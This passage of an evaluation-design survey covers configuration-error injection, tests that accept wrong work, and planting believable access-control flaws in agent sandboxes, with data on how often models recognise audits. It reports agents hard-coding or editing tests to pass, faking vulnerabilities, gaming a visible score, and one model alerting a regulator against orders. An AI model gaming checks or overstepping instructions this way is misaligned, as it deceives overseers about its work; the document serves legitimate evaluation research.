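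All seven patterns come from Puppet scripts. *Security Smells in Infrastructure as Code Scripts* (2025) criticises this restriction because it leaves out popular tools such as Terraform and Ansible. The share of each pattern may be quite different in those tools, so a developer who builds a sandbox around Terraform should not copy the shares from the older study.

### Injectors that imitate slips

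*ConfErr* (Keller, Upadhyaya and Candea, 2008) presents an injector that imitates the mistakes people make when editing configuration files. It draws on a psychological theory that divides human errors into three groups: slips in routine work (about 60%), familiar rules applied in the wrong situation (about 30%), and faulty reasoning about an unfamiliar problem (about 10%).

To imitate slips, ConfErr omits a letter, adds one, changes its case, swaps two adjacent letters, or uses a keyboard map to replace a letter with one from a nearby key, so `port` could become `pirt` but not `pzrt`. It can also omit a setting, repeat it or move it to the wrong section, as someone might when copying and pasting. For errors of reasoning, the designers used a published list of common mistakes in configuring domain name servers, which translate internet names into addresses.

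Keller and colleagues deleted settings and injected typos in three programs, then started each program and ran a simple functional test. The test created, filled and queried a table in the databases, and fetched a web page from Apache.

| | MySQL | Postgres (database) | Apache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors injected | 327 | 98 | 120 |
| Detected at startup | 270 | 76 | 46 |
| Detected only by the functional test | 1 | 0 | 6 |
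| Ignored | 56 | 22 | 68 |

Most errors in the databases would not have lasted beyond the first restart. In one case, a missing digit turned 153600 into 15600, and Postgres stopped with a message that the value had to be at least 16 times another setting. MySQL was less strict. It read `1M0` as 1M, although the administrator probably meant 10M, and when some values were too small, it replaced them with its defaults without warning.

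Some of the ignored errors were not really errors. Postgres and Apache treat upper and lower case alike in the names of settings, so a capitalization mistake has no effect. Others were real but would cause trouble only later. MySQL's backup tool shares a configuration file with the server, but the server does not check the tool's section at startup. A typing error in that section may go unnoticed until a backup fails.

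Keller and colleagues call the injected errors realistic because they follow a theory of how people make mistakes, but acknowledge that simulated errors may be less realistic than those human operators make. The percentages from psychology describe human error in general, and the experiments did not combine typing errors and errors of reasoning in those proportions. The study also does not compare the injected errors with misconfigurations from the field. The keyboard map gives good reason to believe that people make such slips, but not that the slips remain in running systems.

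### Injected errors that were valid settings

*Challenges and Opportunities* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of injecting wrong settings into six widely used servers, including MySQL, Postgres and Apache. The simplest method replaced a value with a random string. The second made a generic change to the existing value, such as deleting it, misspelling it or choosing another value from a list. The third broke a rule for that parameter that the researchers collected from the manual or source code, for example by giving a directory where the program expects a file.

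The researchers looked for parameters whose incorrect values a server handles badly. A server should refuse to start and name the wrong setting, rather than crash later or fail without identifying the cause. If a server passed all its tests and printed no message, the result was unclear, so the researchers read the code to find out why.

| | Random string | General rule | Broken parameter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
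| Settings injected | 1,166 | 5,830 | 3,006 |
| Test failed, with a good error message | 919 | 3,810 | 2,448 |
| Tests passed, with no message | 171 | 1,626 | 332 |
| Of these, values that were valid | 60 | 1,181 | 0 |
| Parameters with a bad reaction | 12 | 15 | 23 |

The third method found the most problems, but collecting the rules took much of the 27 hours of preparation. Random strings needed no preparation and found 10 problems per 1,000 injections, compared with 3 for the general rules.

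The general rules did badly because a fifth of their supposed errors were valid settings. Changing `off` to `OFF` does nothing in a program that ignores case, and replacing one number with another often gives a valid number. When the researchers dropped the two rules responsible for most of these cases, the number of injections fell from 5,830 to 3,498, and they still found all 15 problems.

Li and colleagues were right to treat valid settings as wasted injections, since they were testing how servers react to invalid ones. Applying the same rule to a sandbox would exclude a common kind of misconfiguration, since about half of the parameter mistakes in the 2011 field study were legal values. A different number of connections or a larger buffer could be a real mistake in an installation whose workload it doesn't suit. Li's experiment had no customer or purpose for which the new value could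 be wrong.

Random valid values would still make poor planted flaws, because most would be harmless and some might improve the system. Someone who plants a misconfiguration with valid values has to know what the system is supposed to do, and the agent has to be able to find this out.

Another 431 of the unclear results were errors that the server had silently corrected or misread. If an administrator sets a certain Postgres memory limit to 512, Postgres uses the minimum of 1024 without a message. Several servers read `10O`, with a letter O at the end, as 10. The wrong value can then stay in the file for years without being used. A developer who plants such a value and checks only the file might believe the flaw is active when it has no effect.

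None of these studies put injected and real misconfigurations through the same tests, as researchers have done with mutants and real faults in code. The field data suggest that injectors produce too many illegal values, but the comparison spans different systems, years and selection methods. It also does not measure how closely injected misconfigurations behave like real ones.

### Three changes to one file

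Imagine a program that writes salary reports to a shared server. Its configuration file contains these lines:

```
report_dir = /srv/reports
keep_days = 30
file_mode = 0640
```

The program accepts 1 to 365 for `keep_days`. The last three digits of `file_mode` set the permissions for the file's owner, a group of users and everyone else. A 6 allows reading and writing, a 4 allows only reading, and a 0 allows neither. Here the payroll program owns the reports, the payroll staff can read them, and nobody else has access.

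| Mistake | Changed line | What probably happens | Can it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | `file_mode 0640` | The program refuses to start | Only if the program reads the line later |
| Value out of range | `keep_days = 3650` | The program refuses to start, or uses 365 | Yes, if it corrects the value silently |
| Permission too broad | `file_mode = 0644` | Everything works | Yes |

The missing equals sign would normally last minutes, but it could last longer in a file like MySQL's, where a separate tool reads part of the settings at night.

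The effect of the second mistake depends on how the program handles values outside the range. If it silently uses 365, it deletes reports after one year while the administrator believes it keeps them for ten. This is a real problem, but an agent that looks only at the file may misjudge what the problem is.

With the third mistake, the program starts, writes its reports and passes any test that only checks whether they exist, but anyone with an account on the server can read the salaries. To catch this, a test would have to log in as an unrelated user and try to open a report. A checker that applies only general rules for file permissions would not flag the mistake, because 0644 would be a sensible choice for other files, such as bus timetables.

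The rules that Li and colleagues used would never produce this third mistake, because the only permissions they inject are invalid ones (a fractional number, letters or a number above 7777). A person could easily make it while trying to let an accounting program read the reports, for example. Giving the program access through the payroll group would be safer, but opening the files to everyone takes one keystroke.

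### Checks that accept the wrong work

Suppose an agent's task is to repair the broad permission in this example, but the check only confirms that the program starts and writes a report. The agent can pass without changing anything. This is a shortcut, a way to pass a check without doing the work the check is meant to verify. A shortcut exists even if no agent uses it, and it can be introduced by accident.

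A faulty check can accept incorrect work or reject correct work. Only the first defect is a shortcut in itself, because it lets a solution pass the tests without meeting the specification. The second makes an honest agent fail, and may lead an agent to look for a way around the check.

Experiments on misconfigurations indicate how often ordinary tests accept something wrong. In Keller's study, the functional tests caught only 7 of the 153 errors that the startup checks had missed, although some of the others were harmless. In Li's study, 457 wrong settings passed because the servers' tests were inadequate. For 346 of them, the tests never ran the code that used the setting under the necessary conditions. For the other 111, the tests ran the code but did not check the part of the result that was wrong.

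Apache's tests for the default character set are an example of the latter. When the value was invalid, the server sent web pages labelled `charset=error`, but the tests still passed because they did not check the label. The tests for NGINX, another web server, do check the label for a similar setting. An agent asked to repair the Apache setting could pass Apache's tests with almost any value. Nobody designed this as a trap, and the test writers were probably interested in something else.

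Li and colleagues also had the opposite problem, because 16 of the 56 bad reactions their mutation tool reported were false alarms. In one case, the tool had changed `off` to `OFF`, and an NGINX test failed because it needed the feature to be on. Both values were valid, and the server did what the setting required. The work on code review includes a similar case, in which hardware modules failed a simulation only because their output contained a delay.

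The total number of flawed tests in a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified is a poor measure of shortcuts, because it combines tests that reject correct repairs with tests that accept wrong ones. An auditor has to count the two kinds separately. The first kind makes agents look less capable than they are, while the second makes them look more capable and can teach them to take shortcuts if developers use the tests for training.

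In GraftyVul, an agent found and used a shortcut that produced fake vulnerabilities. The check on each attack counted revealing a secret as proof of a real vulnerability. This was sensible, but the agent had copied the secret into its own code, so an attack could reveal it without a real vulnerability.

This case also shows how an accidental shortcut can differ from an obvious planted one. The agent could cheat because it had access to the running program and the check examined only the secret. Neither of these ordinary features would have looked suspicious alone, and no file offered the agent a way to cheat. The version history that Wei and colleagues deleted would have offered a similar opportunity.

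### Tests that contradict the specification

When a check has an accidental loophole, somebody usually has to read an agent's work to find out whether it passed by using the loophole. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. No solution can satisfy both, so an agent that passes must have departed from the specification, and the pass rate measures how often agents take shortcuts.

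The function that returns the highest temperature in a list can serve as an example. The specification stays the same, but a test now expects 3 for the list [3, 7]. A correct function returns 7 and fails. An agent can pass by adding a special case:

```
if readings == [3, 7]: return 3
```

An agent could also edit the test if it has permission. Agents in ImpossibleBench used methods ranging from changing the tests to redefining how a program compares two values. An agent that follows the specification should leave the test failing and ideally report the contradiction.

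ImpossibleBench constructs its tasks so that the sets S and T have no member in common. Accidental defects rarely eliminate all overlap. The Apache tests accept wrong character sets, but they also accept the right one, so an honest agent passes too. Most tests that reject correct work probably reject only some correct solutions. For example, a test may require particular wording for an error message that the specification never mentions. An agent that reads the test and adopts that wording passes without violating its instructions.

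The two kinds of defect therefore test different behaviour. Contradictions test what an agent does when honest work leads to failure, while loopholes test whether it will avoid the work when it could succeed honestly. An agent that keeps trying until something passes might cheat often when instructions conflict, yet never look for a loophole in a task it can solve. Another might use any loophole it notices but stop when the instructions conflict.

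The contradiction may also be easier to notice. An agent that sees its correct function fail has a reason to compare the test with the specification. If the specification asks for the highest value and the test demands the lower of two, a capable agent may suspect that somebody is testing it. An accidental loophole gives no such signal, because the honest solution passes and the agent may never learn that a wrong one would have passed too.

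Tests and specifications sometimes contradict each other by accident in ordinary projects. For example, a customer asks for a different date format, and a programmer updates the tests but not the specification. An experienced developer might reasonably follow the tests because they are newer. Passing those tests is therefore clear evidence of a shortcut only if the agent was told that the specification has priority. Without that instruction, some agents may pass because they guessed that the specification was out of date.

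None of these studies tests the same agents on both planted and accidental defects in comparable tasks, so it is unknown whether a high rate of shortcuts on impossible tasks predicts a high rate on ordinary ones. Researchers could compare the two directly by taking loopholes that developers accidentally left in real test suites, planting similar ones in other suites, and measuring how often the same agent uses each kind. They would also have to check whether the agent noticed each loophole, to distinguish choosing not to use it from failing to see it.

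## How to plant a credible flaw in an agent sandbox

To measure skill, such as how many access-control flaws an agent can find and repair, a developer needs planted flaws that are about as hard as real ones and take the same kind of work. Knowing that the flaws are planted does little harm, because an agent in a skill test is usually told to look for flaws anyway. For ranking agents, as for ranking tools, the planted flaws can even be harder or easier than real ones, as long as the resulting error is similar for all of them.

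If the goal is instead to observe what an agent does with a chance to exploit a flaw, the flaw should be easy to find and the agent has to believe it is accidental. If the agent suspects a test, it may report the flaw because it thinks somebody is watching, or exploit it because it thinks the exercise is a hacking game. Either way, the developer learns little about what the agent would do in real use.

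### How often agents suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute gave models research tasks they could sabotage in a simulated AI company, and counted how often the models mentioned that they might be in a test (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason before answering. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

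Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A request to retrain an AI model's values may look like a test however well the developer builds the sandbox. Fake-looking command output and tools that the researchers call "suspiciously convenient" are faults of the environment. A planted flaw can cause both kinds of suspicion, since it may look artificial or lie exactly where a dishonest agent would need it.

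These experiments used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, tests another, the target. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of the target's commands, so the files and programs don't need to exist. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways of making such audits more convincing.

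In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each step. A copy of the target model criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like ordinary use. The auditor then rewrites the drafts, and after two rounds the copy picks the most convincing version. The other technique, DISH, runs the target inside the software that developers use with it, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools are genuine.

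To measure the effect, the researchers showed the target model a complete audit and a record of real use and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chose the audit. If the model could not tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%. The researchers tested critique refinement on 149 scenarios of all kinds and DISH on 24 coding scenarios, 12 of which were rewordings of the other 12.

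| Target | All scenarios: plain Petri | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios: plain Petri | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both techniques helped, but even in the best of these results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked out the audit in about three quarters of the pairs. The gains from DISH were statistically significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In the coding scenarios, combining DISH with a version of critique refinement gave the highest rate for every target, such as 9% for GPT-5.5.

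GPT-5.5 almost never mentioned a test during the audits, yet it could pick out nearly all of the tests when shown two records and told that one was a test. Finding no words like "test" in an agent's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the sandbox was convincing. The comparison can overstate awareness, because it tells the model that a test is present. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat stated suspicion as a lower bound on awareness and the comparison as closer to an upper bound.

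Most of the coding scenarios involved high stakes, such as a chance for the model to copy itself to another machine. To control for the task, the researchers also had Petri re-create 50 ordinary Claude Code sessions and compared each with the original. Even with the best single technique, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 picked out the re-creation in more than 80% of pairs. In a similar comparison by Souly and colleagues, the best of the older models was right in 62% of pairs. The two comparisons used different sessions and simulations, so the newer models' greater skill is only one possible explanation for the gap.

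Using real software should remove part of this gap, because commands then return genuine results. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own research code, with opportunities to misbehave. The models seldom showed awareness that they were being tested. When they did, it was usually because a prompt encouraged them to pursue goals, not because of the environment.

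The experiment closest to planting a flaw is in Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, which used Petri to set up five debugging tasks. Each task had a bug that the agent could fix and a test condition that no code could satisfy, and the user asked the agent not to change the tests. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had access to real instructions, tools and codebases. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also flagged the audit as "too clean" less often.

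These experiments all compare whole sessions, so none of them isolates the effect of the flaw. A model may have recognised an audit from the user's messages and paid no attention to the impossible test. In *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a better generator raised the win rate of the user's opening message from 23% to 47%, but the complete conversations were no more convincing than before. The judge often objected that events followed too neat a story. A developer could likewise waste effort polishing a flaw when everything else in the task leads straight to it.

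### One missing check, planted in four ways

Imagine a small web service that sends invoices for many companies. Users may see only their own company's invoices, and most pages load an invoice through a shared function:

```
def load_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = db.get_invoice(invoice_id)
    check_access(user, invoice)
    return invoice
```

The developer wants a version that lets someone at one company read another company's invoices. There are at least four ways to make it.

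Deleting the call to `check_access` is quick, but it puts the flaw on nearly every page, and an existing test that requests another company's invoice will probably fail. It also leaves the function with an unused `user` parameter, which many code checkers report.

Reverting a past fix may produce a more natural flaw. Suppose the page that downloads an invoice as a PDF once called `db.get_invoice(invoice_id)` directly, and a developer replaced this with `load_invoice(user, invoice_id)` after a customer complained. Undoing that change, as FixReverter does with fixes in C programs, brings back a mistake somebody really made. Whoever plants the flaw also has to remove the test that came with the fix.

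A developer can transplant a flaw from another program. For example, a helpdesk system might let any user open any attachment by guessing its number. The invoicing service has no attachments, so the developer adds an attachment feature with the same weakness. GraftyVul automates this kind of transplant for vulnerabilities. For ordinary bugs, *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes SWE-Mirror, which carries reported issues over into repositories already set up to run.

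The last way is to add a useful feature that bypasses the shared check, here an export for accountants:

```
def export_invoices(user, invoice_ids):
    invoices = db.get_invoices(invoice_ids)
    return to_csv(invoices, user.date_format)
```

The programmer has a plausible reason to avoid `load_invoice`, because it would send a separate query for every invoice and this version needs only one. The `user` argument also has a purpose, since it sets the date format. A developer can write the export by hand or, as in BugPilot, ask a model for one without mentioning flaws and keep a version that happens to lack the check.

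The table compares what each method would probably do in this service. The entries are inferences from studies of other programs, since nobody has planted one flaw in all four ways and tested the same agents on it.

| | Delete the line | Undo a past fix | Transplant a flaw | Add the export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | One missing call and an unused argument | Code that developers once used | A real weakness in new code, perhaps in a foreign style | An ordinary oversight in new code |
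| Existing tests | Probably fail | Pass once the fix's own test is gone | Probably pass | Probably pass |
| Where an agent can reach it | Almost every invoice page | The PDF download | The attachment page | The export |
| Traces left | Failing or missing tests, code-checker warnings | The public fix, its bug report and the change log | Unfamiliar names, a feature nobody requested | A large recent change |
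| Certainty about what is wrong | High | High, unless later code closed the hole | Moderate until an attack works | Lowest, because new code may contain other faults |

The restored PDF flaw is the best choice for measuring skill if the agent cannot look up the fix, because people made this mistake in real code and the original repair shows what a correct answer looks like. The export seems better for observing behaviour, because it has no public solution and the missing check has an innocent explanation. The deleted line is good enough for trying out the sandbox itself.

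The agent also needs a reason to come across the flaw. The developer can test whether it reports the missing check by asking it to add a currency column to the export. To test whether it exploits the flaw, the developer can give it an account at one company and ask for a report that also covers a sister company, whose invoices the account isn't allowed to read. An honest agent would say that it lacks access. The export should have a legitimate use in the same task, such as fetching the first company's figures, or it will look planted.

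### Preparing the flaw and its surroundings

In the steps below, "measured" means researchers tested the point with agents in a sandbox, including Petri's simulated ones, and "inferred" means the advice carries over from other settings.

1. Choose the source to suit the purpose (inferred). The comparison of the four methods above is a starting point, and a different program may favour another method. A project without any past access-control fixes, for instance, has nothing to undo.

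2. Fit the flaw to the host code (partly measured). Petri's *Resources*, the tool's guide to its collection of reference material, recommends copying real codebases with few changes instead of inventing them, and some of the codebases it supplies already contain planted bugs and vulnerabilities. Kissane and colleagues measured a clear gain from such material, but real instructions and tools without the codebases also helped substantially. Codebases that matched the task less closely made the audits only slightly less realistic. In the invoicing service, the export should follow the naming, error handling and documentation of the older features. It should also come with a test of its ordinary behaviour if the other features have one. The value of these details is an inference.

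3. Remove strings and constants that give the exercise away (partly measured). *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* reports that models sometimes notice words such as "testbed" or the presence of a tool for submitting answers. The developer should search the code, database and file names for words like "flag", "vulnerable" or "victim", and replace companies called A and B with ordinary names. The labels on the contest backdoors and the arbitrary numbers in LAVA's bugs suggest what else to look for.

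4. Confirm the trigger (inferred). A script should log in at one company, request another company's invoice and receive it. It should also check that the existing tests pass. The script belongs outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot read it, and it should recognise a success from the ordinary contents of the invoice, so that the database needs no secret string.

5. Keep a flawless twin (measured as a design). The twin is the same service with the same export, except that the export checks access to every invoice. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) builds pairs of coding tasks on this principle, changing only one piece of evidence within each pair.

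6. Look for unplanned flaws (partly measured). While building and running *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well agents attack Android apps, the researchers came across 23 vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before. The maintainers have confirmed 12 of them. An invoicing service may well have a second hole too, and an agent that uses it would look innocent to a script that watches only the export.

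Undoing a fix requires extra care at the third step. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways agents obtain a known solution, including downloading the patch, searching for the exact title of the bug report and looking in package archives. Blocking the internet stops these searches, but a model may still remember the solution from training. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) gives both dangers as reasons to test on unpublished tasks.

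Deleting the whole version history is reasonable in a skill test, but a working company's repository would look strange without it. For the export, it is better to keep the old history and add the feature as an ordinary commit with a plausible author, date and message. Whether agents notice such details is unknown.

The twin shows what the agent does when there is nothing to find. If it warns about access control in 30 of 100 runs with the flaw and in 25 of 100 runs without it, most of the warnings are probably routine caution. The twin also helps in interpreting an agent's suspicion that it is being tested, because this suspicion can arise in real sessions too. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently classified genuine Claude Code sessions as tests.

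The developer can check whether the flaw itself causes suspicion by comparing how often agents mention being tested in the flawed version and in its twin without the flaw. Small samples won't settle this. If agents mention it in 12 of 100 runs with the flaw and 10 of 100 without, the difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −7 to +11.

A check for unplanned flaws should test a rule, such as that no user receives an invoice from another company. *MobileCybench* scores attacks with such checks, so it can count attacks on vulnerabilities the researchers didn't know about when they wrote the checks. In the invoicing service, this check would catch an agent that reads the sister company's figures through a forgotten search page.

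The agent can add unplanned flaws by copying the planted one. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in two versions of a repository. In 20 pairs based on real C and C++ projects, similar code elsewhere in the repository was secure in one version and insecure in the other, for example because a bounds check was missing. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower with the insecure code. In 96 tasks to write a web application, the share of solutions that were both correct and secure was only 3.4% lower when the repository already contained insecure applications than when it contained none.

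The invoicing service uses technology similar to that of the web applications, but an agent adding a second export would be working right beside similar code, as in the C and C++ projects, so the risk of copying is hard to predict. Copying the unsafe query is not an attempt to exploit it. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to explain their vulnerable code, the agents reported following code elsewhere in the repository in 76.5% of cases. The developer should therefore record flaws in the agent's own code separately from what it does with the planted flaw.

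The same study shows why an agent's silence about a flaw is hard to interpret. When the researchers asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, so they could often recognize a flaw they had not avoided. If an agent says nothing about the missing check, the developer can ask it to review the export, but only after the run ends, because the question would draw attention to the flaw. If the agent then names the flaw at once, it could have noticed the flaw during the run, but this does not prove that it did.

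### Testing whether the flaw looks planted

Before relying on the export, the developer can test whether a reader, either a person or a model, can tell the planted flaw from a real one. The reader sees two pieces of code, one with the planted flaw and the other with a real missing check from a comparable program. The developer points out both flaws and asks which one was planted. The comparison of whole sessions by Kissane and colleagues is a good model for this test, although applying their method to single flaws is an inference.

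Pointing out the flaws keeps the test from measuring how well the reader finds bugs. Asking which of two flaws was planted also prevents a suspicious reader from calling everything planted. The developer should put the planted flaw first in a random half of the pairs and match the two examples in each pair by length, programming language and type of flaw.

Planted flaws are hard to match with real ones. In another version of their test, Kissane and colleagues hid one audit among many real sessions, and the judge seemed to pick whichever record differed from the others, for instance by being longer. Similarly, if every planted flaw comes from the invoicing service and every real one from elsewhere, a reader could score 100% by recognising the service. Each program in the test should therefore contribute both planted and real flaws.

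Suppose the reader is right in 58 of 100 pairs. If p is the share of correct choices and n the number of pairs, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which gives 0.58 ± 0.097, or about 48% to 68%. The interval includes 50%, so the result does not establish that the reader recognises planted flaws. It also includes 65%, so it does not establish that the reader can't. A developer who reports that "recognition was not significantly better than chance" and treats the flaw as credible would be making a mistake.

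The margin is widest when p is 0.5. To reduce it to five points, the developer needs

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2

or about 385 pairs. If the reader is right in 58% of these, the interval is 53% to 63%, and it can clearly recognise some planted flaws. If it is right in 50%, the interval is 45% to 55%, which leaves room for only slight recognition. The developer should decide in advance how much recognition is acceptable, since a margin of two points would take about 2,400 pairs.

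These numbers assume that every choice is independent. But each of the 77 planted flaws appears in five pairs, so one badly made flaw can add five correct answers. If choices about the same flaw have a correlation of 0.2, the 385 choices are equivalent to 385 / (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 214 independent ones, and the margin grows to nearly seven points. Having five models read the same pairs doesn't solve this, because they may all notice the same clue.

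The choice of reader also matters. In one variant of critique refinement, Ahlqvist and colleagues found that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook the audit for the real session in 83% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 11%. Each model judged audits of itself, so they read different material, but the difference is large. The reader should be the agent the developer wants to test, or a model at least as capable.

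A reader may also get better at telling planted flaws from real ones once it knows the signs. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes an attack agent that recognised decoy computer systems far more often when its prompt listed typical clues. The developer can check for this effect by running the discrimination test twice, the second time giving the reader a list of clues drawn from the code it classified correctly. A big improvement would be a warning to anyone planning to train agents on many such flaws.

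### When a crude flaw is enough

Many skill tests don't need all this work. *SecProbe* (2026) generated 353 tasks in artificial repositories, with experts reviewing the quality, to measure whether agents can identify and repair vulnerabilities. The best of the nine models tested succeeded in 28.33% of cases. The agents had to repair the vulnerabilities whether or not the repositories looked artificial, but the success rate may not apply to real code.

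Agents also misbehave when the opportunity is obvious. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) gave coding agents machine-learning tasks with a visible score that they could raise without improving their results on hidden data. The researchers observed this in 403 of 1,326 runs, and 12 of the 13 agents did it at least once. A developer who only wants examples of cheating, for instance to test a monitoring system, doesn't need a subtle flaw.

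More realism doesn't necessarily change how an agent behaves, either. Kissane and colleagues made their audits more realistic and found no significant difference in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the impossible tests. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed them slightly more often, but with wide margins of error. The researchers call this a preliminary step and warn that the results might be very different for other models, tasks and levels of realism.

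The developer may get more misbehaviour by spending the same money on longer tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared critique refinement with letting the auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30 and try several approaches. For all three models, the worst of the longer attempts was more worrying than what critique refinement produced. But the longer attempts were less realistic, and many drifted from the intended scenario. Among the attempts that stayed close to the scenario, the advantage nearly disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

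Crude tests can either overstate or understate worrying behaviour, which is the strongest evidence against relying on them. Critique refinement raised the scores for such behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered them in GPT-5.5. In one unrefined audit, GPT-5.5 managed a power station's emission records, found evidence of falsified reports and alerted the regulator against orders. In the refined version, where it had no such orders and a manager was available, it raised the matter internally. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more willing to help with harmful requests when they were presented as routine work. The refined scenarios also differed in content, so realism alone may not explain these changes.

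For the invoicing service, a developer could start with the deleted line. If the agent reads the other company's invoices and treats the task as ordinary work, this simpler test has already revealed a problem. If the agent leaves them alone, it may be honest or it may have recognised the test, so the export is then worth building.
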